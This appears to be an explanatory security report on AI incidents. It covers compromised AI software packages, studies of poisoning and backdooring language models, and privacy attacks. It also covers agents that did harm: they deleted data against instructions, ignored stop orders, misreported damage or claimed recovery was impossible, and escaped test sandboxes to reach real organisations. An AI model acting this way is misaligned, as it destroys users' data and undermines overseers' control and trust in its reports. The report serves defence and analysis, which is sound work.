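A stronger version ties the token to the program that requested it. One way to do this is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth. The program creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret, and signs each request with it. The platform accepts a token only with a signature from the matching key, so a thief can't use the token alone. The supplier and the platform both have to build this in. The supplier also has to store the private keys somewhere safer than the tokens, because an intruder who copies both can use the tokens as the Drift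 intruder did.

### Packages that change after approval

A supplier can also be someone who publishes a free software package. Programmers build AI systems largely from packages downloaded from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package runs inside the system, usually with the same access to files and credentials as the code around it.

The postmark-mcp package connected AI agents to an e-mail service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link models to outside tools. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports that the package went through 15 clean releases before its publisher added code to steal e-mail. A Cisco report, summarized by Help Net Security, describes what is probably the same package, a fake e-mail integration on npm that silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker's address. An agent using such a tool would appear to work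 normally, since every message would still reach its intended recipient.

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, so it often runs where the access keys for several of them are stored. In 2026, attackers got altered versions containing a backdoor (hidden code that gives them access) onto PyPI. These versions stayed up for three hours and were downloaded about 47,000 times. Kodathala takes these figures and the postmark-mcp history second-hand from a vendor, Beam AI. The download count also doesn't show how many victims there were, because automated systems may fetch the same package many times a day for one company, and a download doesn't prove that the hidden code ran or took anything.

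Approval at installation can't protect against a package like postmark-mcp. A careful reviewer could have read every line of the first 15 releases and found nothing wrong. The approval covers only the code that the reviewer saw, but many projects are set to accept newer versions automatically. Those projects would install the sixteenth release without another review and give it the same credentials as the fifteenth.

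Pinning a version by its cryptographic hash closes this gap. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. Suppose a clinic approves one release of an e-mail tool, and its developers record the hash of that release in a file that lists every component. The installer then hashes whatever it downloads and stops if the result doesn't match. Recording only the version number would be weaker, because the installer would accept whatever file the registry supplied for that version.

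Pinning keeps the code the same whether it is good or bad, so a clinic that pinned the malicious release would keep installing it. The list must also include the packages that each package depends on, because any of them could carry the hidden code. Pinning blocks security fixes along with malicious updates, so somebody has to review new releases and update the pin. Waiting a few days before each update would help with short attacks such as the one on LiteLLM, which was over in three hours, but it would help less with a theft that nobody notices for weeks. A clinic can pin a downloaded model or dataset the same way, though a hash can't show whether someone tampered with the file before the hash was recorded.

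Customers of a hosted product like Drift have no file to pin, because the code runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier or an intruder can change it at any time.

Kodathala proposes a gateway on a separate machine that checks each action an agent requests. The gateway also holds the agent's credentials and uses them only after approving the action, so an attacker who breaks into the agent's machine finds no long-lived tokens there. This would reduce the damage from a backdoored package on that machine. But the gateway approves a request before the tool carries it out, so it would probably miss a tool that accepts a permitted e-mail and then adds a hidden recipient. It also collects credentials in one place, much as Drift did for its customers, and Kodathala acknowledges that a fully compromised gateway defeats the design.

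### Which controls would have helped, and who could apply them

| Control | Who could apply it | Salesloft Drift | Malicious packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier review | Customer | Unlikely to reveal the intruder | Would have approved the clean releases |
| Component inventory | Customer | Faster response | Faster response |
| Narrow permissions | Customer, as far as the product and platform allow | Less data to steal | Less for the hidden code to reach |
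| Short-lived tokens | Platform and supplier | Little help if refresh tokens last | Little help while the code is running |
| Limits on where a token works | Customer, if the supplier and platform support it | Stopped the theft at Okta | None if the code runs on an approved machine |
| Alerts on bulk export | Customer, using the platform's logs | Too late for the export itself | Possible for large thefts |
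| Fast revocation | Supplier, platform or customer | Came after the export | Limits later misuse of stolen keys |
| Pinning by hash | Whoever installs the package | Not possible for customers | Blocks unreviewed changes |

Reviewing Salesloft before signing a contract would probably not have prevented the theft. A questionnaire can't detect an intruder who arrives later, and Salesloft itself evidently missed this one for months. A review is more useful for settling which controls the customer can enforce without trusting the supplier. Since late 2023, Okta has required its critical suppliers to support IP address restrictions, single sign-on and detailed logs, and those requirements helped when two of the suppliers were breached.

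Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss. Cloudflare used Drift to give website visitors a way to contact it, yet Drift's token could export the text of every support case. Drift may have needed some of that access for features that Cloudflare used, but a contact form seems unlikely to need all of it. The monitoring company Dynatrace lost only business contact details because it didn't keep support cases in Salesforce. Customers who can't set a token's permissions precisely can still limit what it exposes by keeping data such as Social Security numbers and passwords out of their sales database.

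Making access tokens expire quickly would have done little by itself, because the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens and could have exchanged them for new access tokens. The refresh tokens would also have had to expire or change. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. If it had already been doing this, on a random day of the week, the replacement would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling between the first login and the bulk export four and a half days later. But the intruder could have exported everything on the first evening, and anyone still inside Drift's systems could have stolen the new secrets.

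An alert on the bulk export would have come too late, since few security teams can read an alert and cut off a connection within three and a half minutes. To stop the export, the platform would have needed to hold large exports automatically until someone approved them. An alert on the first login from an unfamiliar address would have left more than four days to act. Cloudflare recommends both kinds of alert, but warns that logs of traffic between two outside services are hard to collect.

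Revoking the Salesforce tokens on 20 August prevented further use, but the intruder had already finished copying data. Companies still needed to change the passwords and keys in the stolen text quickly. On 9 August, before taking anything from Cloudflare, the same intruder had tried a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid and its origin is unclear, but the attempt suggests that the intruder tested secrets soon after finding them. A company that first heard about the theft on 23 August had already left its exposed passwords unchanged for days.

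An inventory of connections shortens that delay. Salesloft could replace the OAuth credentials that it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves at each service, so they needed to know which services they had connected. The software company Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, but it knew that it used Drift and investigated. It found that its Salesforce records were safe but that the intruder might have been able to read one mailbox. For packages, the equivalent inventory lists every component and version in each system, so a company can quickly check whether it ever installed the altered LiteLLM.

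Only Salesloft could have protected the tokens where it stored them, or noticed the intruder in its GitHub account in March. It hasn't explained how the intruder got in, so outsiders can't tell which safeguard failed there. For its customers, the best-supported root cause is that the tokens worked from any IP address, because that is what Okta had prevented.

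## Attacks on training data, and private data recovered from models

Drift's customers lost records they kept in a sales database. If a company trains a model on such records, the model itself may reveal some of them, because training leaves traces of the data in the model's weights. Outsiders may also be able to insert text into the training data and change how the model behaves. A company that rents a model depends on the developer to prevent both problems.

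### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd string of characters. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the backdoor.

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute,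 Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each made of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models. They then gave the models 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured how random the continuations were.

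A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The backdoor made the model write nonsense after the trigger, which is close to harmless because it leaks no data and a user would notice it at once. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic calls such behaviours "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant.

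They did plant a more dangerous behavior during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually protect better than they can protect the web.

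### Whether the poison gets in and stays in

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chances of doing this through comments posted under web pages. The researchers replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages and ran those copies through a typical developer's filters. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages sampled, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

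At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The real number is probably higher, because this estimate counts every page with a comment section as open, including those where a moderator might delete the comment. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

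Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more harmful backdoor through all of training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well on standard benchmarks as agents trained on clean text.

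In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. Causing a harmful action therefore seems to take far more poisoned data than causing gibberish, although the two experiments differ too much to calculate a ratio.

The evidence on whether clean training removes a backdoor is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, then deactivated it. The same kind of training left the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents almost unchanged. Studies also differ on the effect of model size. In Graf and colleagues' tests, which planted a preference for one brand over another, larger models lost more of the poison's influence after fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor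 was stronger in larger models. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for those.

Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data and that limits on the deployed agent are more practical. They suggest running it in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), giving it only the permissions it needs, and screening its commands before they run. A hospital that rents a model can apply these limits itself, and they would also restrict an agent that has followed a hidden instruction in an e-mail.

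### Files that run code

Loading a model file can run an attacker's code even if the model itself is sound. Programs often save a model as a checkpoint, a file containing its weights and sometimes other objects. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, also store instructions for rebuilding those objects, which the program carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can add commands to these instructions, which run with all the program's permissions. The malicious packages described earlier work in a similar way, but people tend to think of a model file as data and may be less careful with it.

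Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular library of image models. Opening a malicious checkpoint could run an attacker's code. Version 1.0.26 fixed the flaw, and the notice lists no victims. Formats such as safetensors, which store only the weights and a plain description of them, prevent this kind of attack as long as the program loading the model doesn't also run code supplied with it.

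Datasets can do the same, and Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public library of models and datasets, was attacked this way. In July 2026, an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited the software processing it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face first said that both weaknesses the intruder used allowed code to run. According to a summary by the software company Elastic, it corrected this in a later timeline, which said that one disclosed files and the other ran code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, reaching some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. Willison identifies the intruder as an OpenAI agent that had broken out of its sandbox.

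The training dataset used in this attack caused harm while a machine was preparing it, before any model was trained on it, so the attack did not poison a model.

### Telling who was in the data, and getting the data back

A model usually predicts text from its training data a little more confidently than similar text that was not in that data. Membership inference uses this difference to tell whether a particular record was used for training. The attacker must already have the record or a good guess at it, and compares the model's confidence on it with the confidence on similar records that were not used. The attacker gains no new text but can still learn something private. For example, if a clinic trained the model only on records of patients with HIV, finding out that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

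Extraction recovers the training text itself. A developer can test for it by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. Inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers, may recover only an approximation, such as a likeness of someone's face from a face-recognition model. The two terms overlap for language models.

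In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested whether several of Google's Gemma models would reproduce their training text, using about a million samples. They gave each model 50 tokens from a sample and counted the text as memorized if the next 50 tokens it produced matched the original exactly or nearly. All the models trained in the usual way had memorized some of the text, though newer models had memorized less than older ones. The researchers detected no memorization in VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model they had trained with differential privacy.

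### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Its definition is:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the randomized training procedure, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record. S is any set of possible results, such as all the trained models that would lead an intruder to conclude that Anna's record was used. P is the probability of getting a result in that set, and e is the constant, about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and smaller values give more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, including when D and D′ are swapped.

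Suppose a clinic trains a model with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0. An intruder has a test that wrongly flags Anna's record as included 10% of the time when the clinic trains without it. If the clinic does include her record, the test can flag it at most 2.718 times as often, or 27.2% of the time. An intruder who starts out 50% sure that her record was included can never become more than about 73% sure (2.718 divided by 3.718). This holds for any test, including tests not yet invented, and even if the intruder knows every other patient's record.

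The guarantee weakens quickly as ε rises. At ε = 8, the same intruder could in theory become 99.97% sure, though real attacks may fall well short of that.

The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a person's details appeared in three sequences, the guarantee for that person would weaken to ε = 6. Some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted separately.

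### What it costs in accuracy

To do this, the training software caps how far any one example can change the weights, then adds random noise to each update. The model learns less as a result. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to estimate what percentage of the claims were correct. The table combines some of their results with VaultGemma's scores on two standard tests.

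| Test | Ordinary training | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (Sinha and colleagues) | 71.3 | 51.8 (ε = 2) |
| Trivia questions (Sinha and colleagues) | 39.8 | 11.2 (ε = 2) |
| Science articles, private from the start (Ramesh and colleagues) | 50.4 | 39.5 (ε = 2) |
| Science articles, private fine-tuning only (Ramesh and colleagues) | 56.1 | 53.5 (ε = 8) |
| Articles on AI, private fine-tuning only (Ramesh and colleagues) | 37.7 | 31.6 (ε = 8) |

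The first three rows compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3, which is the same size but has a newer design, so part of the gap may come from the design. Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Private fine-tuning is less demanding, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, and at ε = 8 its guarantee is weak. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those it was trained on 900 times. This is a serious drawback for a hospital, because the method limits what a model learns from any one example, whether that example contains a patient's address or a rare side effect.

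Often an organization can avoid the problem by not training on private records. It can keep them in a document store and let the model retrieve them when needed. The weights then contain none of these records to extract, but protecting them depends on the store's permission checks, and a check was missing at McKinsey.

### Why the costliest AI incident has so few public cases

Model inversion was the costliest type of AI incident in IBM's survey, averaging $6.07 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that data poisoning was also among the costliest. Yet few breaches of either kind are publicly documented. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology complained that suitable case studies of attacks on AI were scarce.

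The average may be based on very few companies. IBM doesn't say how many of the roughly 120 AI-related breaches involved inversion. If twelve did, eleven breaches of ordinary cost and one of $18 million would produce the same average.

Undetected attacks can't explain the gap between the survey and the public record, because a company can't report the cost of an attack it never noticed. The respondents must have noticed something, and either they didn't disclose it publicly or it was not inversion in the technical sense. Attacks of this kind may still go undetected in general. An attacker extracts data by asking the model questions, as ordinary users do, and this removes nothing from the system. Even someone who sees the output may mistake a real address for an invented one.

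Loose labeling seems the more likely explanation. To establish inversion, a company would need evidence that the data came from the model's weights and not from a connected database, and few companies could easily produce it. Baker Donelson describes inversion simply as extracting sensitive data from a model, and a manager might reasonably say that of any chatbot that disclosed a customer's file. IBM itself groups inversion with prompt injection as "behavioral attacks", according to the news site OODA Loop. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* lists compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%) as the most common root causes of the AI incidents, and these are common ways to reach stored data.

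These attacks may also be rare. Extraction gives a thief fragments that are hard to verify, rather than the complete records with names attached that an open database would provide. We can't tell from the catalogues whether the attacks are rare, partly because ROGUE-AI's entry rule makes poisoning cases less likely to qualify. Without access to the survey's individual cases, we can best read the $6.07 million as the cost of incidents that companies called inversion.

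### What training controls could have changed

Neither differential privacy nor filtering poisoned examples out of the training data would have helped at Serviceaide, Sears Home Services or McKinsey, or in the Drift thefts. In each case the exposed text was in a database, where anyone who got in could read it regardless of how the model was trained. Most of these organizations probably rented their models, so the same may not be true of a hospital that trains a model on its own patients' files and lets outsiders query it.

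Hugging Face is the exception. A rule against running code supplied with a dataset would have blocked one of the intruder's two routes. The intruder would also have had much more trouble getting further if the machine that processed uploads had held no credentials for other systems and had no connection to them. Both are ordinary security measures, applied at the point where training data enters.

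## Harm done by AI agents that nobody attacked

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and no person had told them to attack the company. Outside such tests, agents have mostly done harm while working for their legitimate users, by taking steps that seemed to help with the task but destroyed or exposed something valuable. Most of the ROGUE-AI incidents that did harm in the wild had no attacker.

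### A bad decision and a broad permission

An agent that nobody attacked does harm only when the model chooses a harmful action and its credentials allow that action. A model that tries to delete a database with a read-only login gets an error message. A login that can delete the database is harmless until someone or something misuses it, which may take months.

A coding agent told to repair a web page may find the password to the live database in a configuration file and use it. It may also run a sensible command on the wrong folder or account, or take a drastic step that an employee would have checked with somebody first. Wang and colleagues mention coding agents that put internal screenshots into public code repositories under employees' accounts.

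Agents can also lose instructions. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "don't delete anything yet", the model continues working without that instruction.

Sometimes a flaw in somebody else's software lets an agent do harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell an Australian news report about OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking service didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.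 Two researchers found a similar missing check on the McHire website, but they were looking for one, while the gym's customer only wanted a place in a class.

### The Replit deletion

People build applications on Replit by describing what they want to an agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. SaaStr later published its account of what went wrong.

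The first mistake was in the platform's design. At the time, Replit applications used one database for both development and live data, so anything the agent tried while building could affect real records. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that development and live data shared a database.

After about nine days of work, Lemkin wanted the agent to stop making changes, and by SaaStr's count he warned it eleven times in capital letters. But this freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit had no setting to enforce it, and no mode in which Lemkin could discuss plans with the agent without letting it edit.

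During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that returned nothing, then deleted 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked. That explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because the model generated it afterwards.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. SaaStr calls the false statement an attempt at concealment, but its account also contains a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without that information, a model can easily give a confident wrong answer. Lemkin could have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future. False reports of this kind are common in experiments too. When Wang and colleagues had agents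 repeat reported incidents, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Lemkin made the deletion public on 18 July. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to SFist (2025), and that his team had started separating development databases from live ones over the weekend. The Stack reported that he also pointed out that Replit kept backups and offered a one-click restore.

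The agent decided to run destructive commands during a freeze, and these did harm because the development session had permission to change live data. If the agent had run the same commands on a separate test database, Lemkin would have lost some test records and perhaps an afternoon's work. Wang and colleagues, who reconstructed the incident, also point to the shared database as the cause.

Replit has since changed the agent's permissions so that it can read live data through a read-only copy but can't modify the live database, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. This restriction doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Some risk remains because changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach the live one when the user publishes the application. Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. Some older applications may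 still use one database for both development and live data, according to the same documentation.

### A course platform deleted in one command

Alexey Grigorev looks after the course platform at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he explains how he lost the platform.

He managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers, databases and networks according to written instructions. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. It can delete anything listed there, and it treats anything not listed as nonexistent.

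Grigorev put a new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code, the agent he was using, had advised keeping them separate. He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one, so on the evening of 26 February, Terraform began to build everything again. He noticed, stopped it partway and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

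While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. Terraform's list now described the live course platform. The agent then said it would be "cleaner and simpler" to remove the duplicates through Terraform, and ran the command that destroys everything on the list.

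The command deleted two and a half years of homework and projects, the network and servers around the database, and the automatic backups. AWS, which hosted the platform, found a backup copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it after 24 hours. To get a quick response, he had upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill.

The agent ran a command to destroy everything on a list without checking what the list contained. It could do this because the same cloud credentials covered the new website, the live platform and the platform's backups. Grigorev read the agent's announcement of this step beforehand and let the command run because it sounded logical. He calls the incident his own fault.

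### A wallet and an inbox

Two OpenClaw users lost money or messages in February 2026 after their agents lost part of a conversation.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave his agent, Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 and told it to have fun. He describes what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Strangers created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Lobstar Wilde began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens at a time and sending them to people who begged for money online.

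Then the session crashed, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent reconstructed its habits from old transcripts, but it no longer had a record of owning about 52 million tokens. When somebody asked for about $320, it bought roughly that amount in tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase, and sent it all.

Pash first suspected prompt injection but found none. The beggar's story about a sick uncle was probably invented, but the beggar asked for $320, so the story doesn't explain the size of the transfer. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) repeats observers' guess that a decimal error or the interface was to blame, while the summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says that the agent misread the request. Pash's explanation is more convincing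 because it accounts for the exact amount sent and he had the agent's records.

Whale Alert values the transfer at $441,788, close to Pash's figure. Both figures are based on the market price, but nobody could be sure of selling a twentieth of a new cryptocurrency's supply at that price. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000.

The other user was Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She asked her agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in posts that Willison quotes, Yue says her original instruction was lost in the process.

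The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Over about three minutes, Yue asked from her phone what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It kept deleting until she ran to the computer. Goldman writes that she lost the entire inbox, but Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 e-mails. The smaller figure fits Yue's screenshot better, because one command in it spared recent messages and any on a list of messages to keep.

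Yue blamed compaction, but her explanation may be incomplete. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she might have missed something. Either way, the agent had more access than the task required, because it could have suggested deletions with read-only access.

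| Case | The agent's decision | The permission that made it harmful | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | Write access to live data from a development session | Lemkin restored the data |
| DataTalks.Club | Destroyed everything on an outdated list | Cloud credentials that covered the live platform and its backups | AWS restored the data after 24 hours |
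| Wallet transfer | Sent its whole balance instead of about $300 | Free use of the wallet, with no effective limit on a transfer | None; the transaction was irreversible |
| OpenClaw e-mails | Deleted messages without approval | Power to delete when the task needed only reading | Not clear from the accounts |

### Agents that reached outside their tests

In several incidents in 2026, agents reached real organizations while developers or a government institute were testing how well the agents could hack. The agents had orders to break into practice targets, so these incidents don't show how often an agent deployed to customers, such as a company's office assistant, would do the same. Lu and Bengio report that roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic later disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during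 security exercises. An agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's public software project. Australia's government is also investigating an OpenAI agent's access to its health portals.

The test environments had some of the same weaknesses as the customers' systems. Anthropic's agents were told they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open, much as Replit's development sessions had an open route to live data. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but could communicate through a shared internal service. Both companies detected the problems late. OpenAI staff noticed some unauthorized communication in late May, but the wider investigation began only on 19 July, and Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old records. One of Anthropic's older models continued after recognizing that its target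 was probably real, while a newer one stopped at that point. Better models may therefore make such incidents rarer, but a working barrier would have protected the outside organizations from both models.

### Whether accidents belong under security

Many people think of security as protection against adversaries, which would put an agent's deletion of the wrong database in the same category as software bugs and careless administration. The distinction between attacks and accidents matters in practice because prompt injection filters scan for planted instructions, and these incidents contained none.

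But security is also defined by what it protects, usually the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. The published screenshots were no longer confidential, the gym's waiting list was wrong, and DataTalks.Club's students couldn't reach their coursework for a day. The harm to the people affected would have been the same if a criminal had caused it.

The controls overlap heavily too. Wang and colleagues cite a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder for the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it largely to limit the damage from accidents and errors. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in a file that Grigorev's agent read, the agent could have run the same destructive command with the same credentials. Removing its permission to delete the live platform would have prevented both the accident and such an attack, so it makes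 sense for a security team to deal with these incidents even if it doesn't call them attacks.

It is harder to say whether these incidents are breaches, because a breach requires an unauthorized action. Lemkin and Yue had explicitly forbidden the actions, though the software allowed them. Grigorev had asked for only duplicates to be deleted. Pash, however, had told his agent to do whatever it wanted with the wallet, and it already gave tokens away regularly. The wallet transfer was therefore closer to an expensive mistake than to a breach.

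Organizations also have reasons to stress one part of the cause over the other. Press reports blamed a 2025 AWS outage on a coding tool that had deleted and recreated an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Wang and colleagues cite both accounts, which are compatible. A company that sells agents may prefer to talk about the customer's permissions, but it is still partly at fault if its product sets those permissions by default, as Replit's did.

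### How common excess access is

The best available figures on excess access come from a 1Password survey of 1,000 staff at US companies with at least 250 employees, according to Waxell's *AI Agents Touch 2x Approved Data*. Help Net Security reports that 71% of respondents said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organizations, agents reached data they weren't approved to use, and across the survey they accessed roughly twice as much data as had been approved.

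The last figure is probably rough, because most respondents presumably had to estimate it. A company that knew exactly which data its agents had touched without approval could block them. 1Password also has a commercial interest in the answer. ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks* describes 1Password's Unified Access product, which lets companies deploy agents while keeping control of their credentials.

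Even so, the survey suggests that the problems in the four cases above are not limited to unlucky enthusiasts. One respondent, who runs IT operations at a mid-sized company, described an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. Nobody attacked it and nothing was deleted, but the company's reports were wrong until staff traced the error. Such events rarely make the news, so public catalogues probably miss most of them.

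Respondents disagreed widely about who is held accountable when an agent causes harm, and 65% thought the responsibility should lie with a different person. Five percent named the agent itself. Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, argued that responsibility should lie with whoever authorized the agent's access. That argument suits 1Password, which is building a product that would tie each credential to that person, but such a rule would also give someone in each organization a reason to refuse unnecessary access.

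### Designing an agent's permissions

Separate credentials for testing and live use would have prevented the Replit deletion and protected DataTalks.Club. An agent that builds or repairs software usually needs only a copy of the data, and a person or a fixed release process can move finished work to the live system. Keeping the copy in a separate database offers little protection if the agent holds passwords to both. Grigorev says he is considering separate AWS accounts for development and live use.

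A successful test doesn't show that wider permissions are safe. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox, where compaction caused no problems, but a larger mailbox created a condition that her test hadn't included.

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that suggests which e-mails to delete needs permission to read them, but not to delete them. An agent that gives away a few hundred dollars at a time could have a wallet that holds only that much, which would have limited Pash's loss even if the agent had forgotten everything. SaaStr recommends that agents get access to live systems only with explicit, temporary authorization and a record of what they do. The scope of the access matters more than its duration, because an agent can delete a database in seconds.

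When an agent does need to change things, the software can make its actions reversible, such as by moving deleted messages to a trash folder or holding a large payment for a day. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days before deleting it permanently. Reversibility works well against lost data, the most common harm among the real-world ROGUE-AI incidents, but it doesn't help with disclosure, since nobody can recall a screenshot once strangers have copied it.

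Backups need to be stored where the agent can't delete them. Grigorev had daily backups, but the command that deleted his database also deleted them. He now keeps some backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a script also builds a new database from the latest automatic backup and runs a query to check that it works. He has also turned on deletion protection, but he notes that anyone with the right access can turn it off by command. An agent with full credentials has that access. The safest backup is therefore one in a separate account whose credentials the agent has never had.

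A confirmation requirement is dependable only if the software enforces it. Yue had told her agent to wait for approval, but that instruction existed only in the conversation, and once it was gone, nothing prevented the agent from acting without approval. Her orders to stop also relied on the agent to follow them, whereas withdrawing its access to the mailbox would not have depended on the agent's compliance.

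Enforced confirmation can still fail because people approve by habit, as many testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done. Grigorev, by contrast, was paying attention and had already stopped Terraform once that evening, but he approved the command because he, like the agent, believed it would remove only duplicates.

Wang and colleagues tested confirmation with a simulated user who approved only actions that the task had asked for. Each of the five models ran 27 sessions this way, and none did any harm. But GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in only 7 of its 27 sessions (26%), compared with 40% without any defence. Real people are likely to be less strict, which would let more tasks finish but also let more mistakes through.

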